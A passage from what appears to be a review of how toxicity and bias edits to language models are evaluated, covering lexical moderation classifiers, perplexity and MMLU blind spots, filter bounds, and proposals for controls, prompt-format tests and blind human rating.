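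*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* uses a better design, with pairs of sentences that use the same word for different purposes. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages and measured how reliably each ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than a native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company, but the test sentences are public.

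A language model with written instructions may be a better judge. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gave several detectors a definition of toxicity and compared their labels with human ones on 766 social media posts. GPT-5.4 mini agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for one kind of post, but it doesn't show how the model treats dialects.

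### Swear words on both sides of the test

GLOSS keeps a direction only if it promotes words from a list of bad words, and Yang and colleagues computed a toxicity direction from five swear words. If the classifier that grades the edited model also relies on swear words, both the method and the test can miss toxic text that contains none.

Suppose 40% of a model's texts are insults with swear words, which score 0.9 for toxicity. Another 10% are polite insults, which score 0.2, and the remaining 50% are harmless and score 0.05. The average is 0.405. If an edit replaces the swear words with milder ones, all insults score 0.2 and the average falls by 69% to 0.125, even though half of the texts are still insults.

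This concern applies to Detoxify, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative to Perspective. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It was also trained on data that Jigsaw released, so switching from Perspective to Detoxify is not an independent check.

Some evidence suggests that toxicity classifiers respond to more than a list of banned words. When Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on such a list, the chance that at least one of 25 texts was toxic fell only from 88% to 81% after toxic prompts, and from 48% to 43% after harmless ones. An edit that reduces toxicity much more than a word ban under the same conditions is probably doing more than suppressing those words. Studies of toxic directions should include this comparison, which takes little effort.

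A stronger check is to select the directions with one signal and grade the text with another. Rodríguez and colleagues scored the output of Linear-AcT with both a trained classifier and Llama 3, and the apparent effect on Gemma was more than twice as large with one as with the other.

### What capability tests miss

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it is sensitive to general damage but not to damage confined to one subject. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text concern sexual health, and an edit cuts the probability the model assigns to each of them to a tenth. Perplexity then rises by 2.3% (a factor of 10^0.01). Several of the toxicity edits raised it more than that, and it is impossible to tell from perplexity alone whether the damage was spread evenly or concentrated in one subject.

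Welbl and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that reject some of a model's texts. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model assigns each text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.046, or a 4.7% increase in perplexity. A filter could therefore reject 99% of texts about female actors while barely affecting perplexity, even on those texts. The researchers conclude that a large gap in loss between groups demonstrates bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.

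The results also depend on the text used for testing. In one study, the strongest training filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic web documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Wikipedia articles, which are often used to measure perplexity, contain little abuse, so testing on them would be a poor way to check whether a model can still process it.

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss damage to a model's writing, because the usual scoring compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 40% and the other three 10% each is marked correct. It is still marked correct if an edit reduces these probabilities to 4% and 1% and moves the rest to meaningless tokens, even though it would then write nonsense if allowed to answer freely. Goyal and colleagues found that a steered GPT-2 kept its benchmark scores while almost all its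 text was incoherent, and this kind of scoring is one possible explanation.

Average scores can also hide losses in capability. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If accuracy in one of them, human sexuality, fell from 70% to 25%, which is chance, the average over subjects would drop by only 0.8 points. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found weaknesses in validity in nearly every paper, and only about half of the papers discussed validity.

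Readers of a model's free writing can notice repetition, incoherence and changes of subject, but they can overlook a loss of ability. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, human raters saw almost no difference in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency after the strongest training filter. Yet the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. All three kinds of test are necessary because each can miss damage that another detects.

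#### Which losses go untested?

Knowledge of sex and medicine is an obvious gap in the capability tests. Some toxic directions also promote words for women's bodies or for the sexes, so removing them could affect a model's answers about contraception, breast cancer or pregnancy. Neither perplexity on Wikipedia nor an average MMLU score would reliably reveal this, so a study would have to ask about these topics directly.

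Pronoun resolution deserves its own test because gender edits act on the information models use for it. DAMA, a gender edit, and ProFS, a toxicity edit, each made at least one model worse at resolving pronouns.

A detoxified model should still recognise abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on their models' hidden states and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic. The score was 0.78 for the original model and 0.73 for the filtered one. This modest loss would weaken methods such as Self-Debias that depend on the model's ability to recognise harmful text. Moderators, doctors and journalists also need models that can summarise a threat or an assault accurately.

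### What a sound test would include

A test needs a control that removes random components, to show how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model. The GLOSS study matched the number of directions in its control, which is a good start. But in a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the state's squared length. A direction for gender or toxicity may account for far more, so removing a random direction may change the model less. A fairer control would also match the size of the change and use many random draws, so that readers can see the normal range of effects.

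Researchers should test several prompt formats and report the worst result along with the average. Nguyen and Tan's race edit failed when the same facts appeared in a list, and Shan and Mueller's race edits increased bias when the label came before the name. Researchers who tested only one format would have missed both failures.

Tests of an edited model should include tasks that require knowledge of social groups. A gender edit should make "he" and "she" closer to equally likely after "The nurse said that", but "she" should remain more likely after "My sister, the nurse, said that". After a toxicity edit, the model should still be able to explain why a slur is offensive and continue a harmless tweet in African American English as fluently as before. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides a way to measure how well models continue text in the dialect. Six open models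 of 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to continue such text in standard English. Steering the hidden states along a dialect direction reduced this tendency about twice as much as the best alternative, so internal edits can also help models preserve dialect.

People should read the output without knowing which version of the model wrote it. Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each text. They included many texts with high automatic toxicity scores, because a random sample from a detoxified model contains too few of these to reveal the classifier's mistakes. Annotators can be biased too. Sabadin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. The annotators should therefore include speakers of the dialects in the test.
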